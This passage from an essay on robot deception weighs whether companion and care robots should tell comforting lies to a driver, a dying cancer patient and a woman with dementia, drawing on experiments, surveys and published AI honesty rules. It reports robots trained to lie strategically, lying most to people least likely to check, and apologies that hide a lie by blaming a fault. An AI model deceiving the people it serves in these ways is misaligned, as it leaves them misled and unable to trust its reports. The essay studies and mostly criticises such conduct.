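Only the robot that wants to do better than Jack reliably tells him the truth. Honesty has no value of its own in the table, so a robot that cares about Jack will lie whenever a lie pleases him more than the truth would.

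Wagner tested the method on NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot looked at a playing card, a person guessed whether it was red or black, and the robot announced the colour without having to show the card. In the cooperative version, both scored points if the person believed the guess was right, and the robot lied after every wrong guess. In the competitive version, the robot scored when the person believed the guess was wrong. An egoistic robot lied after every correct guess, while an altruistic one lied after every wrong guess to make the person feel successful. The robot could make false statements and the points made some of them worthwhile, but Wagner had not given it any concept of lying.

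In a second experiment, the person could now challenge the announcement, and the robot lost 20 points if the person caught it lying. People in orange prisoners' uniforms challenged 80% of the time and people in green doctors' uniforms 20% of the time. A robot that learned about each player, and used the uniform to predict how a new player would behave, lied to the frequent challengers in 25% of rounds and to the others in 92%. A robot that learned nothing lied every time and finished with a worse score, −240 against the learning robot's −160.

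Wagner presents this as an improvement in the robot's ability to decide when to lie. It is one in the game, but it would be alarming in a car, because a robot that considers only the risk of discovery will lie most to the people least likely to check. Jack trusts Gabby and has his eyes on the road, so he resembles the players in green. Wagner calls the experiments demonstrations in somewhat contrived situations and says more realistic tests are needed.

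To judge Gabby's lie, the calculation also has to include what Jack loses if he finds out. Let *b* be the upset that the lie spares him, *p* the chance that he discovers it, and *L* the value of the trust that he then loses. The expected value of the lie is

b − p × L

Suppose the lie spares Jack 1 unit of upset, he has a 5% chance of finding out, perhaps from a passenger or a dashcam recording, and the resulting loss of trust would do 30 units of harm. The expected value of the lie is 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.5, so on average it does more harm than good. The harm and good would balance if the chance of discovery fell to about 3.3%, or if the loss of trust did only 20 units of harm.

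These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the last one. Someone who thinks Jack would laugh off the lie might put the loss at 5 units, which would make the lie worth 0.75. A loss of 30 makes more sense if Gabby also gives safety warnings, because a driver who hesitates before believing one may crash.

The benefit of 1 unit is too high, however, because it comes from comparing the lie with Gabby's bluntest reply. If "He was being rude, and he's gone" spares Jack 0.8 units, the lie adds only 0.2. It then does more good than harm only if the chance of discovery is below 0.7%.

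If Gabby keeps lying, Jack will almost certainly find out. If each lie has an independent 5% chance of being discovered, Jack has a better than even chance of discovering at least one by the fourteenth lie, and a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) by the hundredth. Real discoveries are not independent, which is probably worse for Gabby, because once Jack has caught it inventing a wave, he has reason to doubt the earlier waves and anything else it told him to keep him calm.

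Small lies also create a need for more lies. Indurkhya gives the example of a guest who praises a dish she dislikes and is then given a second helping. He also retells *Liar!*, Isaac Asimov's 1941 story about Herbie, a mind-reading robot that tells people what they want to hear. Herbie falsely tells an ambitious scientist that the director has resigned and chosen him as the successor. Each lie pleases the person who hears it, but the people all work together, and the lies soon cause trouble for the whole group. Gabby's lies about strangers on a motorway are less likely to conflict with one another, but they become harder to sustain if Jack asks follow-up questions, such as whether he knows the man who waved.

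### When a driver finds out

Rogers, Webber and Howard studied what a robot can do after a driver has caught it lying. In *Lying About Lying* (2023), they asked people to drive a simulated car to a hospital with a friend who would die if they took too long. A robot assistant said that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under the speed limit. When they arrived, they learned that there had been no police, and the robot responded in one of five ways:

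- a plain apology for deceiving them
- an emotional apology that begged forgiveness for the deception
- an apology with an explanation, that it had feared they would drive recklessly and thought a lie the best way to slow them down
- a bare "I am sorry" that did not mention deception
- no apology at all, only a statement that they had arrived

The study had 341 participants online, with an average age of 36, and 20 in the laboratory, with an average age of 19. Esposito and colleagues report that 45% of the laboratory participants obeyed the robot, often because they assumed it knew more about the situation than they did. Online, 31% obeyed. For comparison, the paper cites a study without a robot in which "only 11% exceeded speed limits". That wording is probably reversed, since the figure supports the paper's point about the robot's influence only if 11% kept to the limit.

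Trust fell after every response, so none of the apologies fully repaired it. It fell least after the bare "I am sorry." Among the apologies that admitted the lie, the one with an explanation worked best. Esposito and colleagues instead report that the bare apology left trust significantly lower than the rest. Rogers and colleagues themselves conclude that apologies which do not acknowledge intentional deception do best, so Esposito and colleagues may have mistaken a smaller fall in trust for a lower level of trust.

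This is probably because people expect machines to make mistakes but not to lie. A participant who hears only "I am sorry" can assume that a sensor failed. Psychologists distinguish failures of competence from failures of integrity. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, 2019) gives the example of an accountant who files a client's taxes wrongly, either out of ignorance of the law or on purpose. The same attempt to repair trust can work differently in the two cases. When the robot apologizes without admitting that it lied, it makes a failure of integrity look like one of competence.

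The bare apology therefore does well because it deceives the driver a second time. A company that chose its robot's apologies by their effect on trust ratings would end up training it to hide its lies. ChatGPT's suggestion for Gabby relies on the same expectation, since "I didn't quite catch it" sounds like an ordinary technical limitation. If Gabby had already lied about the wave, honesty would require it to admit the lie and explain why it lied, even though Jack might trust it less than if it had blamed the camera.

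The experiment differs considerably from Jack's case. The robot's lie was about a matter of life and death and slowed people down on an urgent journey, whereas Gabby's would be small and meant only to comfort. Participants also met the robot only once, so the results cannot show whether a regular user would forgive it after a month of honest answers.

### How much is known about kind and playful lies

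The wider evidence is limited. Esposito and colleagues found 439 records, but only 16 studies met their conditions, which included testing people whom a robot had actually deceived. The studies date from 2010 to 2023 and had 2,663 participants in total, 1,565 of them in a single study. The researchers measured different outcomes, including trust, amusement, blame and mental workload, often with their own questionnaires, so Esposito and colleagues did not pool the results. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

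Trust usually fell when a robot lied for its own benefit or for nobody's. Gabby's wave belongs to another category, verbal lies about the world that are meant to help the hearer. The review includes only two studies of such lies, with 58 participants in total. One is Shim and Arkin's pill-sorting experiment. In the other, a robot referee secretly evened out the wins in a game, and trust rose or fell depending on whether the players met the honest or the dishonest referee first. This is too little evidence to establish whether kind lies damage trust. Esposito and colleagues also note that researchers have rarely studied robots that leave things out, so replies like "nothing you need to act on" remain largely untested.

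Deception can also be part of an open game. Sellers of Turkish ice cream tease customers by offering a cone on a long rod and pulling it away several times before handing it over. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot arm that does the same with an imitation cone. They recruited 91 people and analysed data from 90. Each person received the cone once directly and once after five tricks in a row, in random order. The researchers had told them the study was about robots handing objects to people but had not mentioned any tricks.

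People enjoyed the teasing robot more, but they rated it as more deceptive and less reliable, ethical, transparent, benevolent and safe. Teasing affected the reliability and safety ratings slightly more than it affected pleasure (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size on which 0.14 counts as large, was 0.50 for both reliability and safety and 0.45 for pleasure). Longer teasing did not significantly change any of the ratings, and people who got hold of the cone did not feel safer than those who failed.

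So even a harmless trick in full view can reduce people's trust in a robot, though the deception may not be the only cause. A rod that darts about near someone's hand may feel unsafe whatever its purpose, and a robot that keeps withdrawing a cone is less reliable at delivering it. Kim and colleagues think such tricks could suit entertainment or shops but would probably be unacceptable in healthcare or transport, where people need to predict what a robot will do.

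Gabby could try an open joke of its own, such as "I think he was conducting an orchestra." Jack would probably understand both that the man had been rude and that Gabby was trying to cheer Jack up. Like the servant's "Madam is not at home", the sentence is false but is not meant to be believed. If Jack took it seriously, Gabby would have to correct him at once. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi similarly allows himself to say something false for a good joke if it is harmless and he clears it up within a few minutes.

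### Rules for the models behind the robots

Robots increasingly speak through general language models, whose developers publish rules about honesty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to think and behave, rules out white lies, such as telling someone that you love a present you dislike. The rule also covers true statements chosen to create a false impression, so it would exclude the remark about the old man's garden as well as Gabby's wave. The constitution does not make honesty an absolute rule, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one.

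Claude may still be tactful by declining to share something, choosing what to emphasise or putting hard facts kindly. Role-play and other statements that both sides understand as performance do not count as lies. Anthropic gives two main reasons for being so strict. As AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what they say about the world and about themselves. Claude also talks to so many people that a lie which seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

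Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should by default not mislead its user by saying something it knows to be untrue or by withholding facts that would materially change the user's understanding. The stated aim is for people to trust both the model's facts and its good intentions towards them. The wave and the sunroof break the rule against saying untrue things. "Nothing you need to act on" is compatible with the rule against withholding facts if the insult makes no real difference to Jack, but not if it was a response to his driving.

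These rules are stricter than ordinary manners. Few people would blame a passenger who told Jack that the man was waving, and thezvi, who holds himself to a strict code, accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely than he does. Rogers (2024), in *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You*, observes that people who fit into society are skilled at handling its norms about lying, and that a robot that learns social skills from them may learn to lie too. On this view, a companion that cannot tell a small, kind lie lacks a social skill that most adults have.

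Scale alone does not determine whether Gabby should lie, because the comfort grows along with the loss of trust. The usual argument from scale is that a passenger lies to one friend, whereas Gabby's software may be running in 10,000 cars. If every driver hears one such lie and 5% find out, 500 drivers will discover they were lied to. But in the earlier calculation, 10,000 lies would spare drivers 10,000 units of upset and lose 15,000 units of trust, the same ratio as for one lie.

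The 10,000 robots share a policy, so a lie discovered in one car is evidence about all the others. Once drivers know that Gabby describes insults as greetings, a report of a friendly wave no longer comforts them, even when it is true. A friend's occasional white lie causes less of this problem because it doesn't make other people's friends less believable. The argument is strongest for lies that a robot would tell routinely, and many drivers might ask Jack's question.

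The strict rule also does Jack little harm, since Gabby can tell him truthfully that the man was rude and has gone. It would do more harm if every truthful reply were painful. How far the rule would bind Gabby depends partly on who builds the robot. OpenAI states that customising a model should never override any principle in its Model Spec that ranks above the lowest level, the guidelines. It encourages outside developers who build on its models to follow this too but, subject to its usage policies, does not require it. A carmaker might therefore still let Gabby call the gesture a friendly wave if it decided that its customers would prefer that.

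## A care robot and a cancer result

In the last of Indurkhya's three stories, a companion robot called Carla looks after Karen, a woman in her nineties who has had a test for cancer. Karen asks, "Have the test results come in yet?" Carla received the report the day before. It shows that the cancer has advanced considerably and that Karen may have only a few weeks to live. The truth matters far more to Karen than it did to the anxious driver, because she could act on it by calling her family together, refusing to go into hospital or asking for stronger pain relief. Nothing in the story suggests that her mind is failing, so these decisions are hers to make.

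The unemotional Carla replies that the report came yesterday and that "the prognosis is that you have three more months to live", although the prognosis in the story itself is a few weeks. Indurkhya probably made a mistake, but it shows the danger of reading out a single number. A prognosis is an estimate, and some patients die much sooner or later than their doctors expect. If Karen plans for three months but has three weeks, Carla's precise answer will have misled her about the time she most needed to plan.

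The lying Carla says the report has come "and you seem to be fine". Karen would sleep well that night. She might tell her daughter to put off a visit until the spring, and blame new pains on her age. She will probably discover the lie, because her symptoms will get worse or her doctor will ring. She would then spend her last weeks depending on a robot she has good reason not to believe.

The tactful Carla says, "I will check for the report later," and offers a cup of tea. The reply implies that Carla doesn't have the report yet, but the report is already in its memory, so Carla has no reason to look for it. Although the reply says nothing false about the report, it is a lie about what Carla knows and what it is going to do. It fits Danaher's description of hidden state deception. It also delays the question only briefly, because Karen can ask again as soon as she has finished her tea.

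ChatGPT's 2023 reply for Carla contains no lie. Carla says she is sorry, confirms that she has the results and adds that "the cancer has advanced considerably". She promises Karen her support and suggests talking to the doctor about treatment. This is much warmer than the bare prognosis and leaves out the countdown. But Karen had asked only whether the results were in. The test in the story was meant to find out whether she had cancer, so one sentence tells her both that she has it and that it is advanced. She gets no chance to send for her daughter first or to say she would rather not hear.

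Carla could instead say, "Yes, they came yesterday. Your doctor should go through them with you. Shall I ring her now?" This answers Karen's question truthfully and leaves the explanation to someone who can discuss treatment and pain relief.

### Whether, when and from whom

The story conflates three decisions: whether Karen should learn the result, when, and from whom. If the robot tells her that she is fine, she doesn't learn it. In ChatGPT's version, she learns it immediately from the robot. With the truthful deferral, she learns it soon from her doctor. Much of the appeal of deceiving Karen comes from imagining a machine telling her over tea that she is dying. That is a reason to change when she hears the result and who tells her, but not to keep it from her.

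A deferral can still reveal bad news. Suppose 30% of the results Carla receives are bad. If it reads out every good result and defers only the bad ones, a deferral always means bad news. If it reads out half of the good results and defers the rest along with the bad ones, the chance of bad news after a deferral is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or about 46%. The chance stays at 30% only if Carla defers every result. Carla should therefore defer clear scans in the same words as bad ones, even though some people will then wait a day for good news.

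Designers could also let Carla see that a report has arrived without letting it read the contents. Carla could then truthfully say that it doesn't know what the report contains, so it would have no reason to lie. Karen could still open the report herself.

Deferring to the doctor works only if the doctor is available soon. If Karen has three weeks left, waiting from Friday to Monday uses up a seventh of that time. And if she says, "Just tell me," Carla has little ground for refusing, because the result is about Karen's own body and she is competent to hear it. Carla could ask whether she wants someone with her and try the on-call doctor. If Karen still wants the result, Carla could warn her that the news is serious and tell her what the report found, giving an estimate of time only if she asks for one. Some designers would forbid this because a robot may misread a medical report or fail to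 notice that a frightened person needs help. Those risks are a good reason to make sure someone comes quickly, but a weak reason to keep Karen's results from her over a weekend.

### From concealment to disclosure

In 1961, an American doctor would probably have hidden the diagnosis from Karen. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* brings together several early surveys of doctors. In *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, Novack, Plumer and colleagues (1979) gave the 1961 questionnaire to the staff of a university hospital 16 years later.

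| Year | Doctors who answered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1953 | 442 in Philadelphia | 31% always told patients the details of the diagnosis |
| 1960 | About 5,000 | 16% always told patients |
| 1961 | 219 in Chicago | 90% generally did not tell patients |
| 1977 | 264 at a university hospital | 97% preferred to tell patients |

The samples differed, and only 264 of the 699 people who received the last questionnaire returned it, so the true change may have been smaller. The reported change was still close to a complete reversal. Most Americans favored disclosure before most doctors did. In 1948, 1955 and 1962, between 60% and 64% said that a person with cancer should know. Nine in ten of the Chicago doctors generally did not tell patients, although *The attitude towards disclosure* calls the public's view "not so different" from the doctors'.

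Novack and colleagues noticed that doctors in both surveys gave clinical experience as the main reason for their policy, even though the two policies were opposite. They concluded that doctors were still relying on emotional conviction rather than properly designed studies. A designer who trains Carla to imitate experienced clinicians should remember that most doctors once cited experience as their reason for concealing a cancer diagnosis.

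Doctors can still withhold some information under therapeutic privilege, a narrow exception for cases where disclosure would itself seriously harm the patient, for example by making a suicide attempt likely. *Disclosing the Truth* describes how doctors in the first half of the twentieth century could withhold whatever they thought might do harm. The modern exception has to be narrower because grave news upsets almost everyone, and if distress were enough, doctors could hide nearly every terminal illness.

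Carla cannot use this privilege, because it depends on a clinician's judgement about a particular patient, and Carla has only a report and Karen's questions about it. If Karen's doctor did make such a judgement, Carla could refer her questions to the doctor, but telling Karen that she is fine would go well beyond withholding the result.

Karen also has a right not to know. She may decline the details and ask her doctor to discuss them with someone else. Like the right to be informed, this right protects her control over her own life, so neither her family nor Carla can exercise it for her without her consent. She can decline the result only if she knows there is one, and the promise to check later takes that choice away. A robot could handle this more gently by asking her before the test how she would want to receive the news.

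### What patients want to hear

Doctors tend to underestimate how many patients want the truth. In the survey reported in *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, 98.1% of patients said they would want to be informed even of a terminal condition, but 14.7% of physicians believed their patients would want only the family to know, or would not want to know at all. Some patients may change their minds when they actually have such an illness, but a robot that assumes a patient wants to be protected from the facts will usually be wrong about people like those in the survey.

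People may want to know their diagnosis but not their prognosis. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* (Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 737 people in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, between 2019 and 2021. In the group labelled cancer patients, 84% thought that a patient should learn her diagnosis, but only 36% thought that she should learn of a poor prognosis. Among doctors, the figures were 99% and 7%. The "cancer patients" group also includes relatives, who seem to outnumber the patients, since the abstract gives 16% of the sample as relatives and 11.4% as patients.

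Other answers from the same group suggest the opposite. About 90% wanted patients to hear of every significant change in their condition or expected outcome, which seems to include a poor prognosis. And 81% wanted patients to take part in end-of-life discussions, which is hard for patients who don't know they are dying. Perhaps respondents took the question about "any possible" poor prognosis to mean telling patients everything that might go wrong. The survey gives Carla a reason to wait until Karen asks before telling her how many weeks she has left, but it is poor evidence for hiding from Karen that she is dying.

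Doctors who conceal a diagnosis often do so to prevent distress. In *Palliative care in Mozambique*, doctors gave 39 answers explaining why they rarely or never disclosed cancer, and 43.6% of these mentioned psychological harm. This is the harm doctors expect, and those who never tell patients have little chance to find out whether they are right. The truth would very probably distress Karen, but getting weaker every day while everyone says she is well may distress her too.

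Malli and colleagues cite evidence that patient-centred disclosure improves satisfaction and helps people keep to their treatment. The second benefit may matter little to Karen, who might have no treatment left to follow. But knowing her result could let her decide how to use her remaining time, including where she will die and who will be with her.

### Telling the family first

In many places, doctors speak to the family before the patient. *Cancer physicians' attitude towards treatment of the elderly cancer patient* reports a survey from a developed Asian country in which 54% of the doctors would tell an older patient's family first. Only 9% would tell an older patient directly, compared with 61% for a younger patient. The same doctors gave both sets of answers, so the patient's age matters and national culture alone cannot explain the difference. Their most common reason for not telling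 an older patient was the family's wishes, which 84% chose. None of them would tell only the family and never the patient.

The doctors in Mozambique held a similar mix of views. About 62% thought it important to tell patients of an unfavourable prognosis, and 60% preferred to tell the family first. In both countries, much of what looks like concealment is about who is told first. Even so, a patient whose news is delayed may never hear it, especially if they have only a few weeks to live.

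Opinions also vary a good deal within countries. *Attitudes of Physicians in Jordan Towards Non-Disclosure of Health Information* divides 164 doctors in Amman into those who were always truthful and those who were not, and finds that most would welcome a law requiring disclosure. In one of the Iranian studies covered by *Attitudes toward Telling the Truth to Cancer Patients in Iran*, 85% of a small group of doctors and nurses thought patients should know. In the Jeddah survey, 43% of patients and relatives combined agreed that a doctor should withhold information if a family member asks, while 51% disagreed.

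A person may also want the truth but be willing to leave the decision to others. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* (Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues, 2004) reports replies from 246 registered voters in a ward of Tokyo. Among those who wanted full disclosure of a diagnosis without delay, 70% would still go along with the doctor's discretion and 66% with their family's decision. A robot that recorded only "wants full disclosure" would miss this willingness to defer.

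*Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) found that Korean Americans and Mexican Americans were more likely than African Americans and European Americans to favour decisions by the family. These were only tendencies, and the study recommended asking each patient whether they want to receive information and make decisions themselves or leave this to their family. Carla should not infer Karen's preference from her surname.

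In Lulu Wang's film *The Farewell* (2019), a Chinese grandmother has lung cancer, and her doctor and relatives hide it from her. The relatives arrange a wedding so that everyone can see her one last time. Her granddaughter, who lives in the United States, objects to the deception. Wang based the film on her own grandmother, whose doctors said in 2013 that she had three months to live. According to Indurkhya, she was still doing well when the film came out six years later.

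The true story is a good argument against presenting a prognosis of three months as fact. It is much weaker evidence that the lie helped, because nobody knows how the grandmother would have done had she known. The family defends the lie by saying they were carrying the burden of the news for her. Carla cannot use that defence just because Karen's son tells it to keep quiet, since Karen may never have wanted her son to decide.

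If Karen did want that, Carla would not need to lie. It could say, "The results are here. Your son has them, as you asked, and he's coming this evening." This respects a family-centred arrangement and tells Karen who has her results. Families sometimes hide a death as well as a diagnosis, and the case is harder when the robot has to impersonate the dead person.

### Matthias's conditions

The philosopher Andreas Matthias proposed a test for deception by care robots in *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015). He was mainly concerned with robots that mislead users about their own capabilities, but his test can also cover what Carla says about the report. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) summarises his four conditions: a lie must serve the patient's best interests, increase her autonomy, cause no harm and be transparent.

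**Best interests.** Telling Karen that she is fine gives her a calm evening but takes away her chance to prepare. The promise to check later serves her better if her daughter is due in an hour and Karen would want her there, but the truthful deferral could also delay the news until her daughter arrives.

Both lies fail to respect Karen's autonomy. Telling her she is fine leaves her planning for a future she does not have, and promising to check later stops her from deciding whether to hear the result now.

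A false all-clear could delay Karen's pain relief and keep her family away. Waiting an hour to tell her the result would probably do no medical harm, but she would trust Carla less if she found out the robot had had the report all along.

**Transparency** is the hardest condition to meet, because a lie will not work if Karen can see through it. Carla could confess afterwards, but by then it would be too late for Karen to choose. The condition makes more sense if Karen agreed in advance that Carla may hold back bad news until her daughter arrives. Karen would then know what "later" might mean, so Carla would hardly be deceiving her.

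Later proposals lead to a similar result. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (2025) would allow "minimally-necessary deception", limited to what the person's wellbeing requires. Rosalind Abdool, in a 2015 thesis on deceiving patients, looks for a significant chance of benefit and no plausible alternative, and treats mental capacity and the risk of serious distrust as constraints. Neither proposal supports lying to Karen, because she is competent and Carla has a truthful alternative. Patients who cannot retain the truth raise different problems.

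### A doctor on a video screen

A human doctor has already used a robot to give a patient news like Karen's. In March 2019, an ambulance took Ernest Quintana, who was 78 and had chronic lung disease, to a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California. The next evening, a robot with a video screen rolled into his room in intensive care. According to CBS News' *Fremont Kaiser Patient Told He's Dying Via Tele-Robot Doctor Visit* (2019), the doctor on the screen said there was "no lung left" to work with. When Quintana's granddaughter asked about hospice care at home, the doctor said he did not know whether Quintana would get home. Quintana died the next day.

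He was hard of hearing in his right ear, and the robot could not reach the other side of the bed, so his granddaughter had to repeat the doctor's words. She had expected a routine visit. CBS News' *Bereaved Family Upset Kaiser Used Robot To Tell Father He Would Die* reports that his daughter Catherine had just left his bedside. A nurse was in the room but stayed silent, according to MPR News' *In telling man he would soon die, technology overwhelms humanity* (2019).

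The family already knew Quintana was dying, and they did not accuse the doctor of lying. Catherine Quintana did not object to the technology for ordinary medical news, but said news of this kind "should be done by a human being and not a machine". Kaiser replied that the word "robot" was inaccurate because a physician had been speaking live. It said the visit followed earlier conversations in person and was not used to deliver the initial diagnosis. It also said it regretted falling short of the family's expectations.

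Kaiser was right that a human doctor gave the news, but this does not answer the complaint, because the doctor could not move to Quintana's good ear or sit beside him. Krasniansky, in *Navigating Sensitive Hospital Conversations in the Age of Telemedicine*, compares such a visit to a poor bedside manner and notes that American telemedicine law deals mainly with fraud and privacy. Hospitals must therefore decide for themselves which conversations need someone in the room.

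The case does not show that giving bad news by video is always cruel. Steve Pantilat, who headed palliative medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told reporters that video meetings can be warm and intimate and that some doctors lack compassion in person. A warning, a way for Quintana to hear properly and a nurse who helped might have made this visit bearable. Carla might have some advantages over the hospital's machine, because Karen knows the robot, and it could speak on whichever side she hears best. But no doctor would be involved unless Carla called one.

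The conversation had faults, but it gave Quintana information that he used. Afterwards he told his granddaughter who should have his belongings and made her promise to look after her grandmother. He would probably have missed that chance if he had heard a reassuring lie that evening instead.

### Results that arrive before the doctor

Recent studies suggest that most patients would not choose to hear the result from Carla. In the focus groups described in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), participants rated their comfort with several uses of AI from 1 to 5. An AI scribe that takes notes during a visit scored 4.24. An AI-generated human that replaces the doctor in giving a new diagnosis scored 1.68, the lowest rating, and nobody gave it a 5.

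This reluctance may persist even when the AI is more accurate. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (2025), patients preparing for surgery preferred less accurate information from a human doctor to more accurate information from an AI system alone. The cancer survivors interviewed for *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors' Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools* (2025) all preferred a health professional for advice about their cancer, though some would ask a chatbot about a minor side effect. None of these studies tested a familiar home robot delivering a real terminal diagnosis.

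*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* (2026) describes people diagnosed with cancer within the previous six months. Some test reports reached them before a clinician had explained the findings, so they gave screenshots to a chatbot and asked what the findings meant. Unlike the people surveyed, who were offered a doctor, these patients were choosing between a chatbot and an unexplained report.

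Karen could do the same with her own report. If Carla tells her to wait for the doctor and the doctor doesn't call for four days, Karen may ask another system, which has no information about her and may answer as quickly as ChatGPT did in 2023. So a hospital that wants Carla to leave grave results to a doctor has to make sure the doctor calls Karen before, or very soon after, it releases the report.

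## A robot asked by a woman with dementia about her dead husband

Maria is an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease who has a robotic medical assistant at home. It does the chores, monitors her mood and vital signs, and can answer questions, although its designers keep its conversations short so that she won't mistake it for her doctor or a relative. One day she asks it when her husband, Steven, will be home. He died about three years ago. The robot has a record of his death, but Maria can't remember that he died because of her illness. The robot tells her he will be home soon.

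Rosero and colleagues wrote this story as an example of external state deception, Danaher's term for misleading someone about the world. Like Karen's false all-clear, the robot's lie is comforting and concerns something very important to the hearer. But Karen needed to hear her result only once and could then have spent weeks acting on it. Maria may grieve for Steven as if he had just died, then forget the news within minutes. If she asks four times a day, a robot that always corrects her will tell her about his death 1,460 times a year, and she still will not remember it.

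Kirtley and Williamson (2016) point out in *What is Truth?*, their report on a British inquiry into lying in dementia care, that people with dementia can keep their emotional memory after losing their memory for recent facts. So if the robot tells Maria the truth, she could be miserable all evening without knowing why. The lie could also leave her restless long after she has forgotten whom she is waiting for.

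But the truth does not always bring fresh grief. For *Telling 'a good' or 'white lie'*, Casey, Lynch and colleagues held focus groups in Ireland and Northern Ireland with 18 unpaid carers and 14 people with memory problems. One carer had told their mother that her husband was dead, watched her go through "the whole grieving process", and resolved not to do it again. Another had dreaded telling their mother about deaths but found that she now accepted them, sometimes saying "oh dear, I must have forgotten that".

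In *Disclosure of Spousal Death to Patients with Dementia*, Kato, Nakazawa and colleagues (2023) surveyed 508 care managers in Japan, whom families often consult before telling someone with dementia that their spouse has died. Among managers with experience of telling people, 18% had seen it worsen disturbed mood, thinking or behaviour, and 26% had seen it worsen depression. These figures count managers who had ever seen such a case, so the risk for any one patient may be much lower. The researchers did not ask whether telling people had benefits, or about repeating the news to someone who had forgotten it. The truth could harm Maria, but a robot would be wrong to assume that it will devastate her every time.

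### What readers thought of the lie

About a third of the 498 people in Rosero and colleagues' online study read Maria's story, and the rest read one of two others. In the second story, researchers place a robot in a home goods store to see how the staff adjust to it. While helping a worker called Anita carry a large couch, the robot says it will feel really sore tomorrow, although it cannot feel anything. Anita is concerned, tells it to stop and asks another worker to take its place. In the third story, a guest called Alex stays in a holiday house in an area that has had several recent robberies. A robot housekeeper records video while it cleans the house, without Alex's knowledge.

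Readers rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour, from −100 to +100, and how deceptive it was, from 0 to 100. They also said whether it was deceptive at all and how they would justify it.

| Story | Readers | Mean approval | Mean deceptiveness | Called it deceptive | Called it unjustifiable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie about Steven | 169 | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 | 10 |
| Claim of soreness | 166 | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 | 38 |
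| Secret filming | 161 | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 | 58 |

(The groups add up to 496, two fewer than the total in the paper.)

Readers found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the complaint about soreness, yet their approval of the two differed by 62 points. They seem to have judged the robots largely by the purpose of the deception. Of the 98 people who gave one of the common justifications for the lie to Maria, 64 mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings. One wrote that "lying is the least bad option". Only 45 people gave a common justification for the complaint, and nearly all of them said the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues. To explain the filming, 23 people suggested security and 15 suggested checking the quality of the cleaning.

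The stories also differed in whom readers considered deceptive besides the robot. In the filming story, 111 people named the owner or manager of the house, 16 named the programmer or creator, and only 32 named just the robot. In Maria's story, 132 named only the robot, 36 named a programmer or developer, and 4 named her family or whoever had supplied the robot. The couch story was similar to Maria's, with 123 naming only the robot, 21 the programmer or creator, and 17 Anita or her co-workers. So if a lie like the one to Maria did harm, the public might not think to ask who had decided that the robot should tell it.

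Approval for the lie was mild and far from unanimous. The ratings had a standard deviation of 59.4 points, which would put about a third of them below zero if they followed a bell curve. They did not, so that fraction is only a rough guide. When asked which behaviour they had been judging, only 110 of the 169 readers explicitly named the lie. The readers were 37 on average and spent about five minutes on the whole survey, and Rosero and colleagues did not recruit them as patients or carers. The survey also used only one story for each kind of deception, so other details of a story could have affected its ratings. Anita's robot, for example, left a colleague to do its work, which may have annoyed people more than the pretence did.

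Maria's story also makes the lie look unavoidable. Readers learn that the truth may bring back painful memories, that Maria will probably ask again if the robot ignores her, and that the robot cannot call her doctor every time. The story leaves out other responses open to carers and the robot, such as "You miss him. Tell me about him." The ratings therefore suggest that many people accept a comforting lie when the only alternatives are silence and a painful truth.

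### What dementia carers would say to Maria

The inquiry behind *What is Truth?* had a panel of 21, including two people with dementia. The panel placed carers' responses on a spectrum from telling the whole truth to lying. Each response could be adapted into a reply to Maria.

| Response | What the robot could say | What may go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting | "Steven died three years ago, Maria. Shall we look at his photographs?" | She grieves again and then forgets why |
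| Responding to the feeling | "You miss him. Tell me about him." | She repeats the question |
| Distracting | "The tulips are out. Shall we go and see them?" | Whatever prompted the question is still troubling her |
| Going along | "What does he like for supper?" | She becomes surer that he is coming |
| Lying | "He'll be home soon." | She waits for him |

The panel wanted carers to start as close to the whole truth as they could and to move further from it only if the truth caused unnecessary distress. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar ranking by Dresser, who puts distraction first and reserves outright lies for protecting the person from physical or psychological harm. In *A Tangled Web* (2021), Dresser accepts that benevolent deception can be justified but thinks there are often more respectful and less risky ways to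 help.

It is possible to correct someone gently. Kirtley and Williamson describe a care home resident, whom they call Nora, who was looking for her dead husband, John. Staff took her to her room, told her stories about John's life using photographs, and described the beautiful funeral she had attended. They stayed with her while she grieved. She also felt some relief, because she could stop searching. Maria's robot could show her the photographs, but it would need to call a person to sit with her. The panel also thought it wrong to keep reminding someone of a death that distresses them.

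A robot that responds to the feeling treats the question as a clue to what the person needs. Nora might have wanted John himself, or she might have wanted a hug or someone to talk to about the children. Maria may ask for Steven at dusk because she is afraid of spending the night alone. "You miss him. Tell me about him" gives her a chance to say so. Nothing in that reply contradicts the robot's data, and it does not encourage her to expect him. If she later remembered that Steven was dead, she might wish the robot had said more, but she would have little reason to feel tricked.

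She may well ask again, "But when will he be home?" The robot could say that he won't be home today. That is true, but it suggests that he may come tomorrow, so it misleads in the same way as the remark about the old man's garden. If she has a daughter who can take the call, a better answer would be, "I can't bring him home, Maria, but I can ring your daughter. Would you like that?" If Maria asks whether Steven is dead, the robot should say yes and call someone to comfort her. The question suggests that she half knows already, and a denial would make her doubt a true memory.

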